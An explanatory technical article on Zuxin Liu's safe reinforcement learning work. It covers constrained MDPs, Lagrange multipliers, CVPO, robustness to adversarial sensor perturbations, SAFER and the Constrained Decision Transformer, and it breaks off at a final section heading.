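# Zuxin Liu's safe reinforcement learning methods, libraries and offline benchmarks

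## Stating safety as a limit on cost, and why Liu prefers this to a penalty

Zuxin Liu is a machine-learning researcher who works mainly on safe reinforcement learning, which trains robots and other agents to do a task well while keeping the harm they do along the way under a set limit. Liu earned a master's degree and a PhD at Carnegie Mellon University under Ding Zhao, who directs its Safe AI Lab, and spent summers at the drone maker DJI, the driverless-delivery company Nuro and Amazon Web Services. Liu then joined Salesforce AI Research to work on agents that run on large language models. Salesforce's undated author page, *Zuxin Liu*, lists Liu as a research scientist there. Liu had probably left by 2026, since *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2026), which Liu co-wrote, says that Liu contributed "while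 at Salesforce AI Research".

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action. The surroundings then change, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what it observes to an action. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the average total reward over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. A robot that earns a point for each visit to a goal will therefore learn to drive straight at the goal, even if it has to drive through a vase, because hitting the vase doesn't reduce its reward.

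Designers can mend this in two ways. They can subtract something from the reward each time the robot touches the vase, which leaves a single number to maximise. Or they can leave the reward alone and record the contacts in a second number, the cost, with a ceiling on how much of it the policy may run up. Liu's work takes the second course, and its standard model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each next state, and the reward for each such move. A CMDP adds the cost. Write R(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π over an episode, C(π) for its expected total cost, and κ for the cost limit. The problem is then:

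maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ κ

Most RL algorithms can maximise only one number, so a common solution turns the limit back into a penalty and lets training find the size of the penalty. The weight λ on the cost, which is never negative, is a Lagrange multiplier, and the combined objective is:

L(π, λ) = R(π) + λ(κ − C(π))

The algorithm alternates between improving the policy for the current λ, using any ordinary RL method, and adjusting λ. It raises λ if the measured cost is above the limit and lowers it if the cost is below. While the policy keeps exceeding the limit, the penalty grows until it outweighs the reward gained by doing so. When the cost is well below the limit, the penalty shrinks, to a minimum of zero, and training can focus on reward.

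### The argument over penalties

Zuxin Liu's publication list on dblp shows work on safe RL from 2020. That year, in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues gave two reasons to keep safety and performance separate in some applications. First, reward and cost can conflict. If a fire lies between a robot and its goal, going forward gives a higher reward but going back gives a lower cost, and a robot that acts on the sum of the two may oscillate at the edge of the fire. Second, the weight that balances reward and cost is hard to find and differs from one domain to the next.

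A simple example shows exactly what is wrong with weights. Suppose a robot has only three policies to choose from, each policy's cost does not vary between episodes, and the cost limit is 10.

| Policy | Reward | Cost | Reward minus 2 × cost | 10 × reward minus 2 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 5 | 50 | 590 |
| B | 80 | 10 | 60 | 780 |
| C | 100 | 30 | 40 | 940 |

Under the limit of 10, B is the best choice. C earns more reward than the best safe policy and therefore must break the limit, which makes it what Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) call a tempting policy in their survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*. Without tempting policies, a designer could ignore the cost and maximise reward. A fixed penalty weight also selects B if it lies between 1 and 4, so a weight of 2 works. Below 1, the extra 20 of reward from C outweighs its extra 20 of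 cost; above 4, the 5 units of cost that A saves outweigh the 20 of reward it gives up. Multiplying every reward by ten is a change of units that alters nothing about the robot or the vases, but it moves the working range to between 10 and 40. The old weight of 2 then selects C, at three times the limit, while the limit of 10 still gives B.

A defender of penalties will answer that the weight only needs to change from 2 to 20 after the rescaling. Theory largely supports this. Paternain and colleagues, whose proof Xu and colleagues cite, showed that under mild assumptions a CMDP has no duality gap, so the best reward attainable under the limit equals the value of the Lagrangian objective at the right λ. A right weight therefore exists, and a well-chosen penalty often does the same job as a constraint.

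The penalty weight is hard to choose well, though. To learn that the range runs from 1 to 4, the designer must already know the reward and cost of all three policies, which is the kind of information training is meant to provide. A limit of ten contacts per episode means the same thing in any units of reward. After the rescaling, a Lagrange multiplier that started at 2 would rise past 10 automatically, because the cost of C would keep exceeding the limit. The case for constraints is therefore practical, since the algorithm searches for the weight instead of the designer. It is convincing where a designer can state how much harm is tolerable but not what a unit of harm is worth in reward. It is much weaker where harm has a price. Liu and colleagues mention a tomato-picking robot that damages some of the crop. In that case the designer can subtract the price of each damaged tomato from the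 reward, whereas a limit on damaged tomatoes would be arbitrary.

The problem of penalty weights came up again in Liu's work on language-model agents. Yao and colleagues trained agents that may consult a user several times before answering. They first maximised task reward minus a weight times the number of actions that called on the user, and tried three weights. The penalty could spare the user some effort, but it also discouraged the agents from gathering information, which hurt task performance. This only partly supports using constraints instead, because Yao and colleagues put much of the blame on sparse rewards, which give learning too little guidance, and a cost limit with a multiplier would have given the agents a penalty of the same form. They instead dropped the overall weight and penalised particular behaviours at each turn, such as making two requests to the user in a row.

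The guarantee that a right weight exists also does not ensure that the weight will select the best policy within the limit. If B's reward is lowered to 65, B is still the best single policy within the limit, but no weight selects it, because it scores higher than A only for weights below 1 and higher than C only for weights above 1.75. A designer who may randomise can do better than B by running A in 80% of episodes and C in 20%, for an average reward of 68 at an average cost of 10. This mix is the optimum that the theorem refers to, and its matching weight is 1.6. At that weight, A, C and every mix of the two score 52, so the designer still needs the limit to choose this mix over running C every time.

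The same mix exposes a weakness in the limit. A fifth of its episodes cost 30, yet it satisfies the constraint, which applies only to the average. B never costs more than 10 but earns 3 points less reward. Anyone who has to stand near the robot would presumably choose B. Xu and colleagues describe stricter formulations: a state-wise constraint caps the cost at every step, and safe exploration requires every policy used during training to meet the limit, not just the final one. Both are harder to achieve and have a smaller literature. The default in the survey and in most of the field is a looser limit on expected cost per episode, which applies only after training.

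The argument about conflicting signals does little to support Lagrange multipliers, since a multiplier adds reward and cost together just as a fixed penalty does. It favours a method that compares plans by cost first and reward second, without ever adding the two. Xu and colleagues themselves report a finding by Stooke and colleagues that the multiplier can get out of phase with the cost, making training oscillate. Liu's later method, Constrained Variational Policy Optimization, aims for a steadier procedure.

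### The robust cross-entropy method

Liu and colleagues built such a method in 2020 for a robot that starts without a model of how its actions move it or of what counts as unsafe. The only safety information it gets is a signal at each step, 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. It learns both models from data and then uses them to plan.

An ensemble of four or five neural networks predicts the next state from the current state and action. Each network trains on an 80% subset of the data, so the networks tend to disagree more where data are scarce, and their spread indicates how far to trust a prediction. A separate ensemble of decision trees classifies states as safe or unsafe. Since unsafe states are rare, a classifier could look accurate by labelling every state safe. Liu and colleagues guard against this by storing safe and unsafe examples separately and capping the ratio between them in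 training.

The robot plans eight steps ahead, carries out the first action, observes the result, and plans afresh. One round of planning goes as follows:

1. Draw 500 candidate sequences of actions from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.
2. Simulate each candidate with every network in the ensemble. Average the predicted rewards, but take the worst case for cost: a step counts as a violation if even one network predicts an unsafe state.
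3. Pick out the feasible candidates, those with no predicted violation, and keep the 12 with the highest reward, or all of them if there are fewer than 12. If no candidate is feasible, keep the 12 with the lowest cost.
4. Fit the distribution to the kept candidates and draw again, for about eight rounds or until the candidates hardly differ, then return the kept sequence with the highest reward.

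The method sets no exchange rate between reward and cost. It does multiply the cost of a violation by 0.4 for each step of delay, so when every candidate plan is unsafe, an immediate violation counts for more than violations at all seven later steps combined. The robot therefore delays the violation, and may find a safe plan when it replans. The rule is also stricter than a CMDP's limit on average cost, because it requires zero predicted violations at every planned step. But it covers only eight steps and depends on two models, both of which can be wrong.

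Liu and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI. A point robot or a car earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal circle, which then moves, and incurs a cost of 1 for each step on which it enters a hazard zone or touches a vase. Level 2 of the task has more obstacles than level 1. Two comparison planners used the same learned models but subtracted a large penalty from the reward for each violation. One ran the ordinary cross-entropy method, which has the same loop of drawing and refitting but no feasibility check. The other drew 5,000 random sequences and took the best. The table gives the average number of violations in the first 10,000 training steps, rounded to whole numbers.

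| Task | Robust cross-entropy | Cross-entropy with penalty | Random search with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, level 1 | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| Point, level 2 | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| Car, level 1 | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| Car, level 2 | 96 | 578 | 509 |

The robust planner had between 2.6 and 15 times fewer violations than the better of the other two planners, but slightly lower reward. Since all three shared their models, the difference must come from how they choose among plans, and Liu and colleagues have a good explanation. Near a hazard, perhaps only five of the 500 candidate sequences are safe. The ordinary cross-entropy method still selects 12, including seven unsafe ones, and the refitted distribution shifts towards danger. The robust method refits to the five safe ones alone. Raising the penalty would not help, because the seven unsafe sequences would be selected at any weight.

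That is evidence for checking safety before ranking by reward. It is not much evidence about cost limits in general, or about carefully tuned penalties, because Liu and colleagues describe the weight in the rival planners only as "a large positive value" and ran each method with three random seeds. Violations are also not always rare. There were 231 in 10,000 steps on the harder point task, or more than 2% of steps. Liu and colleagues accept that a learner without prior knowledge must make some mistakes early on, and suggest collecting the unsafe data in a simulator or from records of past accidents.

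They also ran three model-free baselines, which learn a policy directly from experience without predicting what comes next. The first was trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which does not account for cost. The second was TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier, and the third was constrained policy optimization, which builds the cost limit into each update. The limit for the last two was 10 per episode. On the easier point task, TRPO with the multiplier took about 4 million steps to converge, while the planners took 10,000, half of them random driving to collect initial data. That is a factor of 400, although the paper gives it as 40. The model-free methods also committed several orders of magnitude more violations in training. A limit of 10 is laxer than a target of zero, but on the harder point task the reward fell steeply as the limit was tightened. Liu and colleagues also replaced Safety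 Gym's simulated laser readings with the relative coordinates of nearby objects, and removed some noisy sensors, to make the motion easier to learn, so their planner faced an easier sensing problem than the one in the standard benchmark.

### Robustness, safety and generalisability

In their survey, Xu and colleagues say a trustworthy RL system must be robust and generalisable as well as safe. They define robustness as good worst-case performance when the sensor readings, the actions the motors carry out, the reward or the response of the surroundings is uncertain. The designer specifies a set of possible disturbances, then looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance over that set. Safety means maximising reward within a constraint on cost, as in the CMDP. Generalisability means good average performance in a target range of environments, which may match the training range, differ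 from it, or change over time. A driverless car needs all three because it must cope with corrupted camera images, avoid collisions, and drive in cities and weather it did not meet in training.

Xu and colleagues suspect that each of these properties reduces task performance somewhat, since a cautious agent avoids rewarding but risky places, and that the three overlap. They present these ideas as hypotheses, with little measurement to support them. Their criticism of benchmarks is more immediately relevant to anyone reading cost figures, because randomly drawn test scenarios seldom include rare catastrophic events, so the measured risk is too low. On the overlap between safety and robustness, they could already cite a result from Liu's work that a policy that is safe with noise-free observations may become unsafe when an adversary perturbs them.

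## Training a policy under a cost limit and testing it against sensor error

A policy should meet its cost limit with accurate sensors before it is tested with faulty ones. The usual way to train such a policy, with a Lagrange multiplier λ, is often unstable. For any fixed policy, the objective R(π) + λ(κ − C(π)) is linear in λ, so the ideal λ is infinite if the policy's cost is above the limit and zero if it is below. The algorithm therefore changes λ in small steps, which means the policy learns from an objective that keeps changing, and training depends heavily on the step size. The robot in the earlier example has a cost of 30, a limit of 10 and a useful range for λ between 1 and 4. If each update adds 0.001 times the excess cost, λ needs 50 updates to reach 1, and the robot breaks the limit throughout. If each update adds 0.1 times the excess, λ reaches 6 after three updates, perhaps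 before the policy has had time to respond, and then makes the policy needlessly cautious.

Liu, Cen and colleagues made this criticism in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and proposed an alternative, CVPO, which solves for a new multiplier at every update.

### Constrained Variational Policy Optimization

CVPO borrows from variational inference, a family of methods for approximating probability distributions. It starts from an unusual question: supposing the task went well, which permitted actions did the robot most likely take? The algorithm first works out a better distribution over actions for a batch of states, without touching the policy network (the expectation step, or E-step). It then trains the network to imitate that distribution (the maximisation step, or M-step). One round goes as follows:

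1. Run the current policy for 20 episodes and add every step to a replay buffer, a store of experience from current and past policies.
2. Draw 300 steps from the buffer and use them to update two critics. The reward critic Q_r(s, a) estimates the future reward that follows action a in state s, and the cost critic Q_c(s, a) estimates the future cost. Both multiply an outcome t steps ahead by γ^t, with γ = 0.99.
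3. Sample 32 actions from the current policy in each of the 300 states, and solve for two numbers, λ and η.
4. Reweight the sampled actions using λ and η.
5. Train the policy network to give the reweighted actions high probability, without moving too far from the old policy.

The reweighted distribution q in step 4 is:

q(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) · exp((Q_r(s, a) − λQ_c(s, a)) / η)

The multiplier λ sets the price of cost. The temperature η sets how sharply q favours the best actions; a high value leaves the probabilities close to those of the old policy. Two limits determine the pair. The expected cost of q, averaged over the batch, must not exceed κ, and q must stay inside a trust region around the old policy. The trust region caps the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, at some δ. Liu and colleagues show that the right λ and η minimise:

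g(η, λ) = λκ + ηδ + η · E_s[log E_a[exp((Q_r(s, a) − λQ_c(s, a)) / η)]]

Here E_s averages over states and E_a over the old policy's actions. The function is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum, and a standard solver can find it.

Suppose the old policy gives three actions equal probability in a single state, for an expected cost of 14. With η = 4, the E-step changes the probabilities like this:

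| Action | Reward value | Cost value | Probability at λ = 0 | Probability at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 30 | 55% | 6% |
| Second | 8 | 10 | 33% | 47% |
| Third | 4 | 2 | 12% | 47% |
| Expected cost | | | about 20 | about 7.5 |

When λ = 0, the first action is the most likely. At λ = 0.5, its score falls to 10 − 15 = −5, while the other two actions both score 3, and the expected reward falls from 8.6 to 6.3. These multipliers are illustrative, but the solver would find λ = 0.5 and η = 4 if the cost limit were 7.5 and the trust region allowed a divergence of 0.21.

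The M-step is stable because it is ordinary supervised learning, with targets that stay fixed while the network trains. A poor λ in one round does not carry over into the next, and training the network never requires a gradient through the cost critic. But CVPO still subtracts λ times cost from reward, and changing κ requires retraining.

The proof that q is the best distribution within both limits assumes that the critics' values are exact and that some distribution inside the trust region has a cost strictly below the limit. If the policy is so far above the limit that no such distribution exists, λ grows without bound and the update mainly reduces cost. Liu and colleagues also give a recovery guarantee. If the old policy meets the limit and the M-step has a smaller trust region than the E-step, the next E-step can still reach a safe distribution after even the worst possible M-step, because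 the old policy remains inside its trust region. To extend this guarantee from one bad M-step to two, they assume a Gaussian policy and shrink the M-step's trust region to less than an eighth of the E-step's, which slows learning.

The bound on the new policy's own cost is much weaker. With γ = 0.99 and an M-step trust region of 0.001, it allows that cost to exceed the limit by about 540 times the largest change in expected cost from following the new policy for one step. The practical algorithm also converts the limit per episode into a limit on discounted cost. The conversion assumes that violations are equally likely at every step, so for a 300-step episode a limit of 10 becomes about 3.2. This assumption is wrong for a policy whose violations cluster near the start or end of the episode.

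### How much of the improvement comes from reusing data

Liu and colleagues tested CVPO on five simulated robot tasks, with ten random seeds. In one, a car earned reward for driving fast around a circle and incurred cost for leaving a strip between two lines. In the other four, a point robot or a car drove to a series of buttons past obstacles, some of which moved in the harder versions. CVPO reached the same reward as the comparison methods with 100 to 1,000 times fewer cumulative violations. It also roughly matched the reward of TRPO trained without a constraint, which surprised the researchers. One possible reason is that TRPO had not found the most rewarding policy.

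Their factor of 100 to 1,000 comes from comparing CVPO with on-policy methods, which learn only from data collected by the current policy and then discard it. CVPO is off-policy, so it can learn from the same step many times, and a robot that needs fewer training steps has fewer chances to hit something. Other off-policy methods share this advantage. In *Safer Reinforcement Learning by Going Off-policy*, Kuznetsov tested six of them on 30 environments and found them safer than on-policy methods at the same level of performance.

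A fairer test of CVPO's update rule is its comparison with three off-policy methods that used a stabilised Lagrange multiplier and networks of the same size. CVPO kept to the limit better than they did, with high reward and steadier training. Liu and colleagues show this in training curves, but they do not separate how much of the headline factor comes from the update rule and how much from data reuse. They also found that, after convergence, the on-policy multiplier methods kept to the limit better than the off-policy ones. Reusing data evidently reduces violations during training but makes it harder to keep to the limit, whereas CVPO reduced violations and still kept to it.

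Liu and his coauthors also claim that CVPO satisfies the constraint in each state and not just on average, because even the upper quartile of its cost after convergence was below the limit. This does not follow, because a policy can have low costs in most measurements and still behave dangerously in particular states. The E-step also constrains only an average over the batch.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that solving the convex problem takes extra computation and that estimating future violations accurately remains difficult. They also made the Safety Gym tasks easier to train on by shortening episodes and, in the Goal tasks, fixing the layout of buttons and obstacles. They say the original versions may need different settings and much longer training.

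### Why an optimal policy has no margin for error

All these cost figures rest on the assumption that the policy observes the true state. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) dropped that assumption in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*. They call a policy feasible if its expected cost is within the limit, and a feasible policy optimal if no other feasible policy earns more reward. A tempting problem has at least one tempting policy, like C in the earlier example.

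In a tempting problem, the optimal policy's expected cost equals the limit. If it were lower, the robot could use a tempting policy in some episodes, as in the earlier mix of A and C, until the average cost reached the limit. It would then get more reward than the optimal policy, which is impossible. The proof needs a policy that can choose at random at the start of an episode and remember its choice, but Liu and colleagues say that most environments give the same result without one. Because an optimal policy is already at the limit, any sensor error that raises its expected cost makes it unsafe.

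Liu and his coauthors model sensor error as an adversary that shifts each number in the observation by at most ε, without changing the robot's true state. In the maximum-cost perturbation, the adversary chooses the false observation that leads the policy to the action with the highest estimated future cost, Q_c, in the true state. The maximum-reward perturbation does the same with estimated future reward, Q_r. The adversary finds both by following gradients back through the critic and the policy network, so it needs access to the policy's internals.

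If the second perturbation raises the reward of an optimal policy, the robot is now following a tempting policy and breaking the cost limit. An operator who monitors only speed or goals reached would not notice the violation. Attacks designed to reduce reward can fail to cause a violation, because a robot that performs badly may also stay away from danger. In a task where a car has to run fast below a speed limit, Liu and colleagues found that a reward-minimising perturbation cut the reward from 561 to 497 and left the cost at zero.

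They also bound the damage from one false observation. Let L measure how sharply the policy's action probabilities can change as the observation changes, p the highest probability of entering an unsafe state at the next step, and C the largest cost of a single step. One false observation then raises the expected future cost by at most:

2Lε(pC + γC/(1 − γ))

With L = 1, ε = 0.05, p = 0.1, C = 1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is about 9.9. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, which allows for a violation at every later step. Reducing p to zero would lower the bound by only 0.01, so it is almost the same for a robot that keeps its distance from danger. The corresponding bound for a whole episode of false observations is useless at these values, because it allows about 20,600 above the limit when the discounted cost cannot exceed 100. Liu and colleagues call the bounds tight because the permitted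 increase vanishes when ε or L is zero, but that is little evidence that they are tight for realistic errors. The bounds are useful qualitatively, because they show that smoother policies and smaller sensor errors limit the harm.

### Training under perturbation

Liu and colleagues then trained policies with PPO-Lagrangian, an on-policy method with a Lagrange multiplier. They used a car, a drone and a legged robot called an ant, each with two tasks. The Run task was to travel between two boundaries under a speed limit, and the Circle task was to follow a circle that extended beyond the safe area. The cost limit was 5 per episode, and ε was 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the others. Every figure is an average over five seeds, with 50 test episodes for each policy.

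For the defence, they perturbed the agent's observations while it collected training data, so PPO-Lagrangian had to meet the cost limit under attack. They increased ε gradually so that the agent could still learn early in training. The table gives the reward without perturbation and the worst cost, which is the higher of the average costs under the two perturbations.

| Task | Ordinary training: reward / worst cost | Trained on maximum-cost perturbation: reward / worst cost | Trained on maximum-reward perturbation: reward / worst cost |
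|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 / 184 | 506 / 0.0 | 498 / 0.0 |
| Drone-Run | 346 / 79 | 263 / 13.5 | 226 / 6.6 |
| Ant-Run | 703 / 121 | 615 / 5.3 | 596 / 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 447 / 89 | 270 / 9.0 | 275 / 2.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 / 24 | 310 / 11.2 | 358 / 6.8 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 / 81 | 122 / 9.0 | 123 / 5.7 |

Without perturbation, the ordinary policies all met the cost limit. Under attack, the car's cost on the Run task rose from 0.2 to 184 in a 200-step episode. The theorem about optimal policies does not explain this, because the trained car's cost had been far below its limit of 5. Presumably the car was driving just below the speed limit, so a small misreading pushed it over at nearly every step. A low average cost therefore does not show that a policy keeps a safe margin.

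The maximum-reward perturbation was stealthy in four of the six tasks, where it raised reward. In the other two, any operator would notice the drop in reward, from 447 to 296 on Car-Circle and from 707 to 122 on Drone-Circle.

Adversarial training reduced the worst cost in every task, but it also reduced reward by 10% to 56%. Policies trained on the maximum-cost perturbation met the cost limit of 5 under that perturbation in all six tasks, but exceeded it under the maximum-reward perturbation in five of them. In theory this is impossible, because no perturbation of the same size can cause more cost than the true maximum-cost one. In practice, the method only approximates that perturbation, using a learned critic and a gradient search, so the guarantee of safety against every bounded perturbation no longer holds.

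Normal sensor error can also make policies unsafe. When Liu and colleagues tested uniform random noise of the same size as the adversarial noise, the ordinary policies exceeded the cost limit in four of the six tasks. A less demanding remedy than adversarial training can work for this kind of error. Policies trained with random noise met the limit under random noise in five tasks, and in four of those they kept at least 96% of the ordinary policy's reward. They remained very unsafe under deliberate attack, with a cost of 184 on Car-Run. Adversarial training is worth its drawbacks where someone may tamper with the sensors, or where rare worst-case errors would be disastrous.

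CVPO had the same weakness. On Car-Circle, its cost rose from 0.02 to 98 under the maximum-cost perturbation. The adversarial training described so far is hard to apply to CVPO because the training needs fresh on-policy data collected under attack. Collecting such data on a real car would mean corrupting its sensors while it drives.

### Robust training without attacking the robot

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) avoided this with SAFER, a method presented in *Towards Robust and Safe Reinforcement Learning with Benign Off-policy Data*. The robot acts on clean observations and stores them in a replay buffer. SAFER keeps CVPO's E-step but adds a second part to the M-step. For each stored state, it computes the maximum-cost perturbation and trains the policy to respond to the perturbed observation with the actions that the E-step selected for the true one. A KL constraint also keeps the new policy's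 response to the perturbed observation close to the old policy's response to the true one.

"Benign" data means data collected without attacks, though the robot can still break the cost limit while it explores. Liu and colleagues report that SAFER incurred far fewer violations in training than the on-policy methods for the same reward, but, as with CVPO, part of that reduction must come from reusing data.

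They tested it on four tasks, again with a cost limit of 5, five seeds and 50 episodes. The table uses the same two measures as the last one. "Adversarial PPO" is the earlier defence, trained on the maximum-cost perturbation.

| Task | CVPO: reward / worst cost | Adversarial PPO: reward / worst cost | SAFER: reward / worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 622 / 44.8 | 468 / 2.1 | 610 / 2.0 |
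| Car-Circle | 297 / 57.2 | 300 / 0.5 | 259 / 0.3 |
| Drone-Run | 347 / 71.3 | 266 / 1.5 | 193 / 0.7 |
| Ant-Run | 687 / 164.7 | 608 / 1.3 | 496 / 1.5 |

SAFER was about as safe as adversarial PPO, though it earned less in three of the four tasks. Small differences in cost between the two mean little, because training and attack settings can matter more than the choice of method. Adversarial PPO's worst cost on Drone-Run, for example, was 13.5 in the 2022 experiments and 1.5 here. More importantly, SAFER achieved this robustness without corrupting the robot's sensors during training. Simply perturbing CVPO's observations during data collection failed. On Drone-Run the resulting policy had a cost of 38 even with clean sensors, and on Car-Circle it earned almost nothing.

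SAFER also needs the ordinary M-step. An adversary can make two different states look identical, so policies that act differently on clean observations may act the same under attack, and they can't be distinguished by training on false observations alone. When Liu and colleagues removed the ordinary M-step, average reward on Ant-Run fell from 522 to 46. The KL constraint mattered more for safety. Loosening it from 0.01 to 0.09 on Car-Circle raised the worst cost from 0 to 5.8, while reward under attack rose from 245 to 333. They acknowledge that SAFER trains slowly and that they tested it only on simple tasks, partly because a cost critic is hard to train when violations are rare and episodes are long.

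### Work since 2023

Later researchers have changed the assumptions about the adversary. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) treats Liu's two perturbations as important contributions but addresses only attacks that reduce reward, so it does not show how to keep a policy within a cost limit. *TCRL* (2026) addresses cost under errors that are correlated over time. Such errors are realistic because a badly calibrated sensor tends to be wrong in the same direction for many steps. The method estimates the worst-case cost under these errors and adds a defence based on reward. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) drops the assumption that an attacker can see inside the policy, so keeping a controller's networks secret is not a sufficient defence.

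An adversary may also act on the environment instead of the sensors, as when another driver cuts in. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) presents an algorithm for this case that learns a model of the environment and plans against the adversary's worst behaviour. Adversarial PPO and SAFER do not train for this case because they leave the environment's response to each action unchanged.

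Research on Lagrange multipliers has continued since CVPO. *Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses* (2026) proposes a method that alternates between updating the policy and the multiplier, for problems whose losses may change adversarially. The aim is to make total violations grow more slowly than the number of episodes, so that the average violation per episode shrinks towards zero. The analysis relies on bounding the size of the multiplier, which addresses in theory the runaway penalties that CVPO was designed to avoid. However, the method is for CMDPs with a linear structure, whereas the robot policies in Liu's experiments are neural networks.

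## Policies whose cost limit can change after training

A driverless car can reasonably have a looser cost limit on an empty motorway than in a crowded city. CVPO and ordinary Lagrange multiplier methods require training a separate policy for each setting, and changing the limit κ partway through training can make the multiplier unstable. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore trained a single policy that takes the limit as an input. According to *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most existing methods still require retraining when the limit changes.

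Liu and colleagues worked in offline RL, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes and never acts during training. A robot trained this way can't hit anything while it learns, but some earlier policy had to produce the recordings, including the unsafe ones.

### Why errors in estimated cost matter more offline

An offline learner can't run its new policy to measure the cost, so it has to estimate the cost from other policies' episodes. Liu and colleagues argue that a small error in this estimate is more harmful than a small error in estimated reward. Suppose a critic overestimates every policy's reward by 3. The best policy still scores highest, so training still picks it. Now suppose the critic underestimates every policy's cost by 3, and the limit is 10. Training settles on a policy with an estimated cost of 10 and a true cost of 13, which is unsafe. If the critic instead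 overestimates cost by 3, the policy ends up with a true cost of 7 and gives up reward unnecessarily.

This argument covers only errors that are the same for every policy. A critic that overrates one unfamiliar action can easily change which policy ranks highest on reward, and many offline RL methods exist to prevent this. A uniform error in reward estimates doesn't change the ranking, but a uniform error in cost estimates can make a policy unsafe or too conservative.

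### Measuring how hard a dataset is

Some datasets make safety easy. If the most rewarding episodes are also safe, a learner can ignore cost and copy them. Liu and colleagues measure this with ε-reducibility, where ε is now a difference in reward and has nothing to do with the sensor errors discussed earlier. For a dataset of episodes τ with total reward R(τ) and total cost C(τ):

ε = max{R(τ) : C(τ) ≤ κ} − max{R(τ) : C(τ) ≥ κ}

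ε is the best reward among episodes within the limit, minus the best reward among episodes at or beyond it. Suppose the limit is 10, the best episode within it has reward 60 and cost 8, and the best episode beyond it has reward 90 and cost 30. Then ε is −30, and a learner that maximizes reward will imitate the second episode and break the limit. ε resembles a tempting policy, but it describes recorded episodes instead of the average results of policies.

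Liu and colleagues conjecture that, for a given task, a smaller ε makes the problem harder. To test this, they took data from two tasks, Ant-Run and Drone-Run, and deleted the unsafe episodes with high rewards, which made ε positive. They then trained three standard offline methods that ignore cost. Normalised cost is the measured cost divided by the limit, so a value above 1 means the policy is unsafe. The three methods' average normalised costs fell from 3.58, 4.20 and 1.08 on the full data to 0.97, 0.85 and 0.28 on the reduced data. This supports the conjecture only weakly, since a method that imitates rewarding episodes will become safer once the rewarding unsafe ones are gone.

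The measure also depends on single episodes, which makes it unreliable for noisy data or highly random tasks. If a poor policy once had a lucky start and earned a reward of 95 at a cost of 5, adding that episode to the example would raise ε from −30 to 5. The dataset would look easy, even though no policy could repeat the result. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and warn against comparing ε between tasks.

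### The Constrained Decision Transformer

The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) avoids both the multiplier and the cost critic. It extends the Decision Transformer, an offline method that treats control as sequence prediction and uses the transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. The Decision Transformer predicts actions from past states and actions and a target reward. CDT adds a target cost:

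1. Label every step of every recorded episode with the reward and the cost that accumulated from that step to the end.
2. Train the network to predict the recorded action from these two labels and the state, along with the labels, states and actions of recent steps. It sees a window of ten steps.
3. At deployment, replace the labels with targets that the operator chooses, such as a reward of 80 and a cost of 10.
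4. Draw an action from the network's output and carry it out.
5. Subtract the reward and cost just received from the targets, and return to step 4. After a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, the targets become 78 and 9.

The countdown lets the policy respond to the cost incurred so far in the episode. A robot that has used nine of its ten units of cost has a target of 1, and should act like the recorded robots that had only one violation still to come. But if it exceeds the limit, the target becomes negative, which never happens in the training data.

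The original Decision Transformer outputs a single action, while CDT outputs a Gaussian distribution over actions. Its training loss is:

−log π(a|o) − w · H[π(·|o)]

Here o is the input sequence, a the recorded action, H the entropy of the distribution, which measures how spread out it is, and w a weight. The first term rewards accurate imitation and the second discourages overconfidence. Liu and colleagues give an example with three actions whose rewards are 1, 2 and 3 and whose costs are 0, 0 and 10. The third action never appears in the data, so a policy may extrapolate that it is the most rewarding and, wrongly, that it is safe. A deterministic policy would then always take it, at a cost of 10, while a policy that chooses in proportion to reward would take it half the time, for an expected cost of 5. Randomness could also lead a policy away from a safe action, so experiments are needed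 to show that it helps.

### Handling impossible requests

An operator can ask for a combination of reward and cost that no recorded episode achieved. In the earlier example, the best safe episode earned a reward of 60 at a cost of 8. If the operator requests a reward of 90 at a cost of 10, the network could stay within the limit but miss the reward, or it could exceed the limit in pursuit of the reward, because ordinary imitation doesn't give the limit priority.

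Liu and colleagues solve this by adding relabelled episodes to the data. They draw a random cost target, then a reward target higher than any recorded episode achieved at that cost. They copy the most rewarding episode within the cost target and raise its reward and cost labels to match the targets, leaving its states and actions unchanged. For example, if the targets are a reward of 90 and a cost of 10, and the copied episode has a reward of 60 and a cost of 8, they add 30 to the reward label and 2 to the cost label at every step. This trains the network to imitate the best safe behaviour on record when the target reward is impossible.

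Lucky episodes are a danger here too, because a single one could become the example to imitate for many requests. Liu and colleagues tried two remedies: choosing at random among episodes near the best safe one, and deleting episodes whose combination of reward and cost is rare. They tested both on Drone-Run after falsely labelling up to 2% of episodes as low-cost. Random choice kept the normalised cost below 1 at every level of mislabelling. Deleting rare episodes failed to do so at 2%, where the cost was 1.32.

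### Results on five tasks

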